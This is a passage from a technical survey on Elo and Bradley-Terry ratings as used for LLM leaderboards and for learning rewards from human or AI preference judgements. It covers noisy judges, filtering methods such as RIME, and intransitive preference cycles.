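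Human judgements gave similar results. On 400 prompts, one model of the Flan family beat a smaller one 64% of the time, and their ratings were consistent for every K and any number of shuffles. Two models of the Dolly family split the verdicts 51 to 49, and their order in a single run was unreliable. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) tested K-factors of 3 and 5 with up to 1,000 shuffles and found that the ranks of some models could remain unstable. The draw study by Tang, Zhang and colleagues also hints that the step size matters. On three arena datasets, Elo's accuracy trailed that of three rival systems by a median of 3.6 percentage points. One of the three, an "online Bradley-Terry" method, uses the same update as Elo with a different step and scale.

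With ordinary Elo updates, ratings on the LMSYS leaderboard varied considerably. Its engineers looked for a K that would keep ratings steady but still let new models climb quickly. They settled on averaging the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes, which steadied them. LMSYS also used the spread across shuffles for its confidence intervals, but these were too wide because they described the uncertainty of a single Elo run rather than the average.

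In December 2023, LMSYS moved from Elo to a batch Bradley-Terry fit because most of the models did not change and every vote was on file. With all the votes available, LMSYS did not need a method that works from the latest result alone. The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings. The main gain was that the confidence intervals became wider for models with few votes, as they should be.

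Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, made the comparison on a smaller set of votes from the same leaderboard. They kept voters with at least 50 votes each, which left 42 voters, 20 models and 4,321 votes, so each model took part in about 430 contests. They compared Elo, averaged over 1,000 shuffles, with a batch fit. The mean squared error of the predictions was 0.1238 for Elo and 0.1234 for the batch fit, a difference well within the noise. (A larger improvement came from also estimating each voter's reliability.)

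The rankings differed only among a few models of similar strength. Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, and the batch fit reversed them. The two had beaten stronger models equally often, but Vicuna had lost less often and Koala had many wins over weaker models. Liu and colleagues conclude that Elo gave those wins too much weight. This is probably because all models start with the same rating, so early wins over weak opponents raise a model's rating as much as wins over strong ones.

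On these leaderboards, a single Elo run is unreliable for pairs with similar ratings, but averaging the ratings over many shuffles of the vote order gives results very close to a batch fit. None of the studies found a large difference between Elo and a batch fit in how well they predict votes.

### What the remedies cost

A smaller K reduces the fluctuation but prolongs the influence of the starting ratings. Dividing K by four halves the typical fluctuation but makes an error in the starting ratings last four times as long. With few comparisons per item, no value of K avoids both problems.

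Steps that shrink over time let the ratings move quickly at first and settle later. Tang, Wang and Jin apply a standard result about gradient descent to Elo with steps proportional to $\sqrt{n/t}$ at comparison $t$. After $T$ comparisons among $n$ items, the average loss of Elo's predictions exceeds that of the best fixed ratings by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{T}}.$$

Four times as many comparisons thus halve the bound on the excess, even if the judge does not follow the Bradley-Terry model. However, late verdicts change the ratings little, so a trajectory that enters late would barely move from its starting rating unless it had a larger step of its own, as newcomers do in chess. Gradient equilibrium also takes longer to reach. For steps that shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the discrepancy in the predicted win rates falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/T$.

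Averaging the ratings over time removes most of the fluctuation without storing any comparison results. It doesn't remove the bias, and the system has to discard the early comparisons, which wastes a lot of human work when people make them. The average also reacts slowly if an item changes.

Shuffling and repeating works well on leaderboards, but it requires the full record of verdicts, and Elo's main convenience is that it doesn't need one. A system with that record can run a single regularised batch fit instead of a hundred or a thousand Elo passes, without having to choose K.

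### When forgetting helps

A fixed step size works better for rating policies that are still learning than for rating recorded trajectories, which never change. With K at 32, a comparison's effect on the rating gap between two equally rated items halves after about seven more comparisons of the pair, so results from an earlier version of a policy soon lose their influence.

Suppose a judge has compared a policy with a fixed rival 500 times and found them equal. Training then raises the policy's log-odds of beating the rival by 1, or 174 rating points. After 50 more comparisons, a batch fit to all 550 verdicts puts the policy's lead at about 15 points, while Elo with K at 32 puts it close to 174, give or take 75.

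According to Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, online updates have the drawback that they never converge and the benefit that they adapt when the data change, while a batch fit converges but does not adapt. LMSYS used to pool the votes for two versions of GPT-4 under one name. When it separated them, the March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to the March version winning 57% of comparisons between the two. LMSYS was unsure whether the model had become worse or the voters and opponents had changed, but either would break the assumption behind a single fixed score.

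Tang, Wang and Jin simulated 1,000 players whose strengths varied and who were matched non-randomly. Elo still predicted results reasonably well, while a more flexible system with several numbers per player did much worse than before. This suggests that Elo is robust to change, but the experiment did not include a batch fit. Theoretical support is limited. The bound above holds when strengths change, but it compares Elo with the best *fixed* ratings, which may be poor if the changes are large. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti list as an open problem whether Elo can be proved to track changing skills.

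A batch fit can also discard old verdicts. In the example, fitting only the latest 50 verdicts gives a lead of 174 points with a standard error of 55, which is better than Elo. Christiano and colleagues did something similar for Atari, training on only the latest 3,000 comparisons. This approach requires choosing a window size, as Elo requires choosing K, and storing the verdicts in the window. The benefit therefore comes from giving recent verdicts more weight, which both methods can do.

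### From leaderboards to trajectories

Leaderboards rate a few models with hundreds or thousands of votes each. A system that cuts new clips for every query has thousands of items, each compared only once, so the order of the comparisons makes no difference. All winners share one Elo rating and all losers another, which makes the ratings perfectly stable but almost uninformative. Order begins to matter once each clip appears in two or three comparisons, but the more serious problem is still that the ratings have barely moved from their starting value.

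The convergence theorem doesn't help with so few comparisons. For 16,000 clips with true scores between −1 and 1, K = 32 and all pairs equally likely, the theorem's initial phase alone would need about 390 comparisons per clip, even if its unspecified constant were as low as 1. The sparse-data simulations of Tang, Wang and Jin also had more comparisons than this case, since players in the sparser setting averaged 200 games each by the end. Gradient equilibrium holds in principle for any sequence, but after a single comparison of two equally rated clips, the predicted and actual win rates still differ by 50 percentage points.

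Groups of answers from a language model lie in between. If each of eight answers has eight matches, as in the Elo system described earlier, and K is 32, a rating moves only about a third of the way to its true value. This shrinkage does little harm, because the usual training method divides the rewards by their spread within the group. But the order of the matches can still decide which of two close answers gets the higher reward. A batch fit to the 32 stored verdicts would remove that source of noise with almost no extra computation.

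A robot's shared reward model, like Elo ratings on a leaderboard, depends on the order of the data if training uses each comparison once, with a fixed step size, and for the same reason. Revisiting stored comparisons in random order, as in the system of Christiano and colleagues, makes the order matter much less.

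## What do mistaken judgements do to the learned reward?

The Bradley-Terry model allows for judges sometimes picking the worse of two similar clips. If the clips' scores differ by half a point, the model predicts that the judge will pick the worse one 38% of the time. At a difference of three points, this falls to 5%. A batch fit uses the frequency of these mistakes to estimate the gap between scores, so the mistakes make the scores noisier but do not bias them.

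*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward models using 300,000 labels that a script drew from the Bradley-Terry model. Of these, 33.6% were mistaken, meaning they differed from the labels of an error-free judge. The scaling curve predicted by the paper's theory still fit the results, though slightly less closely. The theory also predicts that when labels are noisy, it takes more comparisons for the curve to appear.

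Judges can also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the clips are in quality, such as pressing the wrong button, losing attention or misunderstanding the task. The Bradley-Terry model has no term for these mistakes, so when they occur on obvious pairs, a fit can account for them only by shrinking the difference in learned reward between the two clips.

### A constant rate of slips

Suppose the judge accidentally reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the verdicts, whatever the clips. If A would win with probability $p$ without the slips, it now wins with probability

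$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With unlimited verdicts, a plain Bradley-Terry fit estimates the difference in scores as $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.

| True difference | Fitted difference, 10% reversed | Fitted difference, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 0.84 |

When 10% of judgements are mistaken, small differences in the learned reward shrink by about a fifth. Large ones level off below $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points, because even a much better clip can't win more than 90% of its comparisons.

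This compression can change what the agent does. The robot in the earlier example falls in half its attempts to run. Falling is worth 0, shuffling 1.3 and running 3. The robot should try to run, because an attempt is worth 1.5 on average. If the judge compares each gait only with falling and reverses 10% of the verdicts, the fitted values are 0.99 for shuffling and 1.83 for running. An attempt to run then appears to be worth 0.92, so the robot shuffles. Counting draws as half a win had the opposite effect.

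### When the order changes too

If a judge compares two clips only with each other, mistakes do not change which clip gets the higher learned reward, as long as the probability of a mistake, $\varepsilon$, is below one half. Mistakes can change the order when the two clips are ranked through comparisons with other clips.

Suppose the true reward is 0 for a fall, 1.5 for a shuffle, 3 for a walk and 4 for a run. The judge compares shuffles with falls, walks with shuffles, and runs with falls, and reverses 10% of the verdicts. The fitted score is 1.12 for a shuffle, 2.24 for a walk and 2.05 for a run, so walking ranks above running. This happens because the walk's score is the sum of two small gaps, which the reversals shrink less than the single large gap between a run and a fall. More verdicts on the same pairs would not help, but comparing walks directly with runs would move the scores back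 towards the right order.

A shared reward model's parameters are a compromise among all the comparisons, and the pairs that the judge sees most often have the most influence. A mistake on an obvious pair also has a large effect. If the model puts A three points ahead of B, one mistaken verdict for B cancels about 20 correct ones. The mistake also changes the rewards of similar steps in other clips. Enough correct verdicts on those clips can reverse the change, but if there are few, a large network may memorise the mistake.

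### Allowing for slips in the loss

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero even when one clip is far better. The predicted probability becomes

$$p' = 0.9\,p + 0.05,$$

which never rises above 0.95 or falls below 0.05. A random answer is right half the time, so this is the same as assuming that the judge reverses 5% of verdicts. For a general rate, $p' = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$.

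With this change, a verdict can be treated as a mistake during training. If the model scores A six points above B and the judge picks B, both losses push the gap down, but the gradient with respect to the gap has a size of almost 1 under the plain loss and only 0.04 under the adjusted loss. A correct verdict is also discounted when the model's confident prediction is wrong, which is a drawback.

A second method corrects the labels instead, replacing $\mu$ by

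$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\mu - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a win is labelled 1.125 and a loss −0.125. If A should have won, the average label is $0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1$, the same as without mistakes. The preference loss is linear in the label, so its average is also the same as without mistakes. But no probability can match a label above 1, and a network that fits every judgement can lower this loss without limit by widening the gaps between rewards, so the method needs strong regularisation.

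*Label smoothing*, a common remedy, moves labels toward 0.5. A typical version replaces the label $\mu$ with $0.9\mu + 0.05$, so that a win counts as 0.95 instead of 1. This keeps the fitted rewards finite, but it also shrinks reward differences that mistaken judgements have already shrunk. With 10% of judgements reversed, a true difference of 3 appears as 1.83 without smoothing and 1.56 with it.

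A fit that corrects the bias needs more comparisons to reach the same precision. For two equally good clips, it needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many, or 1.6 times at a 10% slip rate and 6.25 times at 30%.

Both corrections also require a good estimate of $\varepsilon$. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the analyst assumes 20%. A clip three points better than its rival wins 86% of the time, but the assumed model allows a win rate of at most 80%, so the fitted gap grows without limit. An estimate that is too low only leaves some of the compression in place. The analyst can measure the rate by mixing in a few pairs whose right answer is certain.

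### Judges who differ in reliability

Some judges are more careful than others. Giving judge $j$ a personal slip rate $\varepsilon_j$ changes the predicted probability to

$$p_j = \varepsilon_j + (1-2\varepsilon_j)\,\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big),$$

and training can fit the slip rates together with the rewards. On a pair with one clearly better clip, a judge's vote then carries a weight of $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_j}{\varepsilon_j}$. This is 2.2 for a judge who errs 10% of the time and 0.41 for one who errs 40% of the time, so one careful judge outweighs five careless ones who all disagree.

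The judges have to compare the same or similar clips, because the fit measures each judge against the others. In Liu, Li and colleagues' work on leaderboard votes, estimating each voter's reliability improved predictions more than replacing Elo with a batch fit did. However, a judge with unusual but consistent taste looks the same as a careless one.

### Scripted judges that make mistakes

Early experiments mostly used scripts that never erred. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a set of imperfect scripted judges, each with one departure from the ideal:

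- The *stochastic* judge answers with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model.
- The *mistake* judge picks the clip with the higher true return, then reverses 10% of the verdicts at random.
- The *myopic* judge gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next one. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps carry just over half the weight.
- The *equal* judge calls a draw when the two returns are close.
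- The *skip* judge declines to compare two clips that both have low returns.

They tested PEBBLE and a modernised version of the 2017 method on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods often did badly with the stochastic and mistake judges. The stochastic judge's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the poor results with that judge probably come from having too few answers to average out the noise. Label smoothing helped only marginally with the mistake judge.

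Draws and skipped questions did no such harm. On the four-legged robot, judges who used them gave better results than an error-free judge who always picked a winner. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later reported a test of PEBBLE in which that robot's return was 620 with the error-free judge, 743 with the judge who declared draws and 776 with the judge who skipped questions.

### Discarding suspect verdicts

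RIME filters judgements by their loss, on the principle that a neural network learns general patterns before it memorises exceptions. A judgement whose loss is still high after some training is therefore suspect.

Let $\rho$ be the largest loss among the verdicts that the system trusted in the last update. The model gave each of those verdicts a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. If a slip had reversed one of them, the recorded verdict would have a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, and so a loss of at least

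$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, for example, a reversed verdict should have a loss of at least 2.35. RIME adds a margin to this threshold because correct verdicts on unfamiliar behaviour can also have high losses. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one. RIME trains on verdicts with losses below the threshold and discards the rest, unless the loss exceeds 6.9, which means the model gave the verdict a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. In that case, RIME reverses the label and trains on it.

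The filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start, so RIME trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

Cheng and colleagues compared this with other remedies, all built on PEBBLE, using a scripted judge that reversed 30% of its answers. It gave between 1,000 and 80,000 answers, depending on the task. The table shows the average return for the two walking robots and the success rate for the two robot-arm tasks.

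| Method | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Loss that grows only linearly with the error in the probability | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping up to 30% of verdicts, those with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing was no better than doing nothing, which fits the calculation above. Dropping the most surprising verdicts did nearly as well as RIME on two of the four tasks, though results varied widely between runs. On the two-legged walker, removing the early training of the reward model alone cut RIME's return from 741 to 457. Removing only the discarding cut it to 492, and removing only the reversals cut it to 693.

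RIME still needed more answers when the judge made more mistakes. With 30% of answers reversed, doubling the number of answers raised the walker's return from 493 to 741 and the success rate at Button Press from 39% to 80%.

Filtering out suspected mistakes can also bias the learned reward. Genuine upsets, in which the worse clip wins, help show how large the gap between two clips' rewards is, so removing them makes the better clip seem certain to win. The filter may also remove correct judgements that contradict a wrong prediction by the reward model, leaving the error uncorrected.

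### Mistakes that follow a pattern

RIME's main tests reversed verdicts at random, but real judges probably make more mistakes on some kinds of clip than on others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with mistakes that follow various patterns. The table shows the average return of a simulated Cheetah over five runs.

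| Verdicts that the script reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Mostly between clips with similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Between clips that the reward model scored most equally | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| A mixture of the last two | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Mistakes between similar clips did relatively little damage, probably because similar clips deserve similar rewards. Mistakes between clips that the model scored equally did much more damage at high error rates. Early in training, those clips may differ greatly in true quality. The script misjudged every such pair, so the model learned to score the worse clip higher. A filter based on loss can't catch these mistakes, because when the model gives both clips even odds, the right and wrong verdicts have the same loss.

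On the two-legged walker, however, mistakes of this kind did less harm than random ones when 10% to 30% of judgements were wrong.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter, including PEBBLE. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the test conditions for the Cheetah, 63% for the two-legged walker and 56% for the four-legged one. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first in 75% of conditions, so only the Cheetah result counts against RIME. Li and colleagues nevertheless take the results as evidence that the filter often fails.

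In another test, the judges were AI models that read images, and they made most of their mistakes when the images were similar. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the wrong verdict 45.8% of the time. The agent still learned to balance the pole fairly well, with a return of −201, where zero is best. When a script reversed the same share of verdicts at random, the return was −2,237. The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the harm. The two larger models were wrong 7.0% and 0.8% of the time. At those rates, random mistakes did slightly less harm than the models' own, although those results come from single runs. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, the judges were wrong 30% to 46% of the time and no agent succeeded.

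### Mistakes by people

Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated Hopper to backflip. The students gave 100 answers, nearly 40% of which disagreed with a reward function written by experts. The Hopper trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE on the same answers. The test was small, but it suggests that filtering can help with real mistakes.

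A judgement that disagrees with the written reward is not necessarily mistaken. Yang, Hsu and colleagues compared people's judgements of a robot hand turning a pen with the reward function for the task. The judgements contradicted it in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random guessing would contradict it in 50%, so the people may have been using different criteria, and corrections for random mistakes can't fix that difference. The agents still did fairly well, perhaps because their training on these tasks also rewarded imitating the recorded behaviour.

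People may also disagree with one another. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports that its method, designed for a single judge, did badly on some crowd-sourced labels, and suggests that this may be because the annotators had different preferences.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, designed a reward model for such crowds. It contains four "experts", each of which gives every step its own reward, and a gate that reads the whole clip and decides how much weight each expert gets:

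$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\text{clip})\; r_{t,k}.$$

An extra term in the loss keeps the gate from relying on a single expert.

They trained it on fixed recordings of three simulated robots, with labels from 100 crowd workers, and used the resulting rewards to train agents. The table shows the average score over six datasets, where 100 is about expert level. For the last column, a script also reversed 30% of the labels that weren't draws.

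| Reward model | Crowd labels | Crowd labels with 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately | 60.7 | – |
| Scores each step separately, with RIME's filter | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| Reads the whole clip | 77.4 | 57.0 |
| Reads the whole clip, with four experts (PrefMoE) | 83.5 | about 74 |

(The paper prints 84.3 for PrefMoE, but its six scores average 83.5.)

RIME's filter raised the simple model's score on the original labels by 6.6 points. A model that read the whole clip without a filter improved more on those labels, but it lost 20 points when a script reversed 30% of them, while the filtered model lost 7.5. PrefMoE scored highest on both the original and the partly reversed labels. However, its lead over RIME is not a fair measure of how much its experts help, because the version of RIME in this test scored each step separately.

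Yuan and colleagues believe that the experts learn different people's criteria, and the evidence partly supports this. With labels from only ten workers, the four experts had almost no advantage over one, and their advantage grew with the size of the crowd while the total number of comparisons stayed the same. However, the gate's input is only the clip and doesn't identify who judged it. The experts can therefore separate kinds of behaviour but not kinds of people, and if two workers disagree about the same pair, the model still has to give one answer.

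Filtering was less useful on five robot-arm tasks with labels from ten workers. It improved the result on two tasks and worsened it on three, and the average success rate went from 62.7% to 62.5%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these labels contained few random mistakes and that the filter discarded useful labels on close pairs.

### A mistake in an Elo system

No single mistake can move an Elo rating by more than $K$. Compared with the right verdict, the wrong one always leaves each rating off by exactly $K$, because

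$$K(1-p) - K(0-p) = K.$$

With $K = 32$, the gap between the two clips is therefore off by 64 points, whether or not the answer was obvious.

Later comparisons gradually reduce the error. If two equally good clips are repeatedly compared with each other, the error halves about every seven comparisons. If each clip is instead compared with other clips whose ratings are accurate, the error in its rating halves after about 15 comparisons.

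A batch fit gives old and new mistakes the same weight, whereas Elo is more sensitive to recent ones. In a batch fit to 100 verdicts on two equally good clips, one mistake shifts the fitted gap by about 7 Elo points, whenever it occurred. Under Elo, a mistake in the first verdict has practically no effect by the hundredth, but a mistake in the hundredth shifts the gap by 64 points.

Forgetting old verdicts doesn't help if the judge keeps making mistakes at the same rate. Elo follows the gradient of the same preference loss, so its ratings drift towards the same compressed values. With 10% of verdicts reversed, a true difference of 521 points shrinks to one that fluctuates around 318.

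A clip that the judge compares only once or twice doesn't fully recover from a mistaken verdict. Suppose a good clip starts at 1500 and wrongly loses its first comparison, against an equally rated clip. Its rating falls to 1484, whereas a correct verdict would have raised it to 1516. If it then beats another clip rated 1500, it rises to 1501, but two correct verdicts would have taken it to 1531. A shared reward model can reduce this error, because correct verdicts on similar clips also raise the misjudged clip's score.

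None of these experiments compares an Elo-based agent with a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same mistaken judgements. The experiments with mistakes all used Bradley-Terry reward models, while Ju and colleagues tested their Elo-based method, ERRL, with scripted judgements that contained no mistakes. ERRL keeps its ratings in a shared critic, so the effect of an isolated mistake should fade as judgements of similar behaviour arrive. A constant rate of mistakes should still compress the ratings, as it does with a Bradley-Terry reward.

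## What happens when judgements go in circles?

Judges sometimes prefer clip A to clip B, B to C, and C to A. These intransitive judgements have no consistent order behind them, unlike a careless judge's mistakes, which contradict an order that exists. No scores can match them, because A would have to score higher than itself. A Bradley-Terry fit and an Elo system still produce scores, but those scores depend on which pairs the judges happened to compare.

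### Where cycles come from

A single judge with several criteria can produce a cycle. Suppose three gaits rank A, B, C from best to worst on speed, B, C, A on steadiness, and C, A, B on how natural they look. A judge who picks whichever gait is better on more criteria prefers A to B (faster and more natural), B to C (faster and steadier), and C to A (steadier and more natural).

Three people who each care about only one of these criteria, a different one for each person, produce the same cycle when a system pools their judgements. Each person ranks the gaits consistently, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with this structure.

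Policies can form a cycle even when individual outcomes do not. Say that one policy produces clips worth 2, 4 or 9 points with equal probability, a second produces clips worth 1, 6 or 8, and a third produces clips worth 3, 5 or 7. A judge compares one random clip from each of two policies and always picks the better clip. The first policy then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. This cycle affects only systems that rate whole policies. A reward model for clips can still score the clips consistently, because each clip has a definite value, and by those values all three policies average five points.

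Voting theorists call such a loop a *Condorcet cycle*. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no item beats all the others, there must be a cycle. If we start with any item and keep moving to one that beats the current item, we can always continue because there is no overall winner, so we must eventually return to an item we have already visited. A cycle can also exist when there is an overall winner. For example, three clumsy gaits can form a cycle while a fourth gait beats them all, and an agent that only needs the best gait can then ignore the cycle.

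### How often do AI judges contradict themselves?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether individual people have circular preferences. The rates below are for AI judges, each of which compared three answers to the same question.

| AI judge | Answers compared | Share of cases with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | From three models of clearly different ability | 4.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | From three models of similar ability | 8.5% |
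| GPT-3.5-Turbo | From the same and other sets of three models | 21–23% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers to open questions | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers to open questions | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Long answers to open questions | 15.3% |

The first three rows come from Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, and the others from Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*. All these judges are older models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

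A judge who tossed a coin for each pair of three answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to that rate. On more than 96% of the questions, at least one of its preferences changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, but it still produced some cycles on questions where order made no difference. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute its cycles partly to the order of the answers and partly to how it compares answers of similar quality.

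Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgements by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing the order at random. Adding a checklist to the instructions reduced cycles slightly, while asking for step-by-step reasoning and allowing ties each increased them.

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 language models contained no cycles when averaged over all the questions, but the win rates still did not fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models being compared, was level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. The difference is 0.19 in log-odds, or 33 Elo points.

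### One cycle, many ratings

Suppose that clip A beats clip B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, each clip wins half its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. Elo ratings fluctuate around equal values. Equal scores predict a 50% chance of winning for each clip in a pair, which is no better than guessing, even though the judges prefer the same clip in each pair 80% of the time.

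Now suppose that nobody compares C with A. A leads B by 1.386 and B leads C by 1.386, so A leads C by 2.77. These scores fit the data as well as possible, but they predict that A would beat C 94% of the time, when A would actually win 20% of the time. The table shows the cases between these extremes.

| Comparisons of C with A, relative to each other pair | A's lead over B, and B's over C | Predicted chance that A beats C |
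|---|---|---|
| Equally many | 0 | 50% |
| Half as many | 0.31 | 65% |
| A tenth as many | 1.00 | 88% |
| None | 1.39 | 94% |

Leaving out a different pair puts a different clip on top. If nobody compares A with B, the order becomes B, C, A.

Elo and a batch fit differ when the choice of pairs changes over time. Suppose judges first compare A with B and B with C many times, then switch to B with C and C with A. Elo first ranks the clips A, B, C and later B, C, A, because later verdicts gradually outweigh early ones. With the same number of comparisons for each pair in each period, a batch fit to both periods puts B 0.24 ahead of A and A 0.24 ahead of C. Neither result is more correct, since no order is right.

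### Ratings that depend on the pairs

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove a general version of this result. Let $x_{ij}$ be the true log-odds that item $i$ beats item $j$. The log-odds are *additive* if, for every three items,

$$x_{ij} + x_{jk} = x_{ik}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when the log-odds are additive. The *final ratings* are the ratings at which the average Elo update is zero. Fitting the model to unlimited data in one batch gives the same ratings. As long as comparisons link all the items, each fixed way of choosing pairs leads to one set of final ratings. By the theorem, if the log-odds are not additive, at least two ways of choosing pairs lead to different final ratings.

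The proof uses the fact that the ratings can match every compared pair exactly if the comparisons link the items without forming a loop. The difference between two items' ratings is then the sum of the log-odds along the path of comparisons between them. If the log-odds are not additive, there are two items connected by two paths with different sums. Choosing pairs that include the first path therefore gives different ratings from choosing pairs that include the second. Gradually changing from one choice to the other produces infinitely many sets of ratings in between.

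The theorem also applies to preferences without cycles. Hamilton and colleagues consider three players who play only rock or scissors, with a coin toss to settle draws. The first plays rock 90% of the time, the second 50% and the third 10%. The first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. The order is clear, but the log-odds of these wins are 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, and the first two add up to only 1.69. If the first and third players never meet, the first player's final lead over the third is therefore 1.69 instead of 2.20.

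Random slips break additivity too, as do draws counted as half a win, so the theorem applies to almost any real collection of judgements. The practical question is how far the log-odds are from additive. They always split into an additive part and a cyclic part, and for three items the cyclic part is the same for each pair:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(x_{AB} + x_{BC} + x_{CA}).$$

Its size is 0.17 for the rock-and-scissors players and 1.386 for the 80% cycle, which has no additive part.

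The dependence on which pairs are compared matters for learning agents because the systems that train them rarely choose pairs at random. Many select the pairs on which the reward model is most uncertain, and all of them draw clips from a policy that changes during training. Hamilton and colleagues point out that ratings may never settle when the choice of pairs depends on earlier results.

### When the ranking is wrong

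Statisticians distinguish two conditions that are weaker than additivity. Both require that the items have some true order.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** an item beats every item below it at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** an item also does at least as well as any item below it against every possible opponent.

Additive log-odds satisfy the strong condition, and the strong condition implies the weak one. The rock-and-scissors players satisfy the strong condition without being additive.

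Tang, Wang and Jin prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their average win rate. This ranking matches the true order under strong stochastic transitivity, but may not under weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B always beats C. The true order is A, B, C, but A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 70%, so the fit ranks B first.

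If some pairs are more likely to be matched than others, even strong stochastic transitivity does not guarantee that the ratings will put players in the right order. In an example with five players, the second-best beats the third-best 60% of the time and does at least as well as the third-best against everyone else, but the two never meet. The third-best plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of those games. The second-best loses nearly every game against the strongest player and wins 70% of its games against the fourth-best, who is almost level with the weakest. The final ratings put the third-best player 3.7 points above the second-best. More games between the same opponents would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. In a simulation, the error remained among players whose ratings were clearly separated by their confidence intervals.

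### What does a fit to several judges estimate?

The 60% example above can come from ten judges who are each consistent. Six rank the clips A, B, C from best to worst, and four rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other clips, but a reward fitted to all the comparisons gives B the highest score.

The *Borda count* gives the same ranking. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an item one point for every item they rank below it. Here A gets 12 points, B gets 14 and C gets 4. Each clip could earn at most 20, so dividing by 20 gives the average win rates of 60%, 70% and 20%. When every pair is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled judges always ranks items by their Borda count.

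B is arguably a reasonable choice, since no judge puts it last and four judges put A last. The weakness of the Borda count is that the winner can depend on which losing clips are included in the comparison. If the system stops showing clip C, A beats B by six judges to four. For a walking robot, the relative reward of two good gaits could change just because the robot no longer produces a third, worse one.

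Munos and colleagues prove the corresponding result for clips that a policy samples with unequal probabilities. The fitted reward then reproduces each clip's average win rate against that policy's other clips. If the Bradley-Terry model does not hold exactly, changing the policy changes the fitted reward, even if the judges' opinions stay the same.

### Do real contests fit the model?

Tang, Wang and Jin also tested the Bradley-Terry model itself, on the eight collections of results that they used to compare Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill. They fitted ratings to half of each collection, then fitted new ratings to the other half and checked whether adding the two players' old ratings as predictors improved the second fit. If the model holds, the old ratings should add only noise. The test rejected the model in six collections. In the other two, votes on language models and games between decks in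 the card game Hearthstone, it rejected the model only when the researchers switched to predictors designed to detect cycles.

The first six rejections look less secure than the last two. The new ratings can already reproduce the difference between the old ones, and the sum of the old ratings can't help on average because the researchers randomised which player they listed first. In principle, these extra predictors should bring no real improvement whether or not the model holds, so the large improvements may come from fits that had not fully converged. A further test used each player's Elo rating at the time of the game. At the larger of two step sizes, it rejected a fixed Bradley-Terry model in all eight collections, but changes in skill could explain that just as cycles could. With up to 12.9 million games in a collection, a test can also detect departures from the model that are too small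 to matter.

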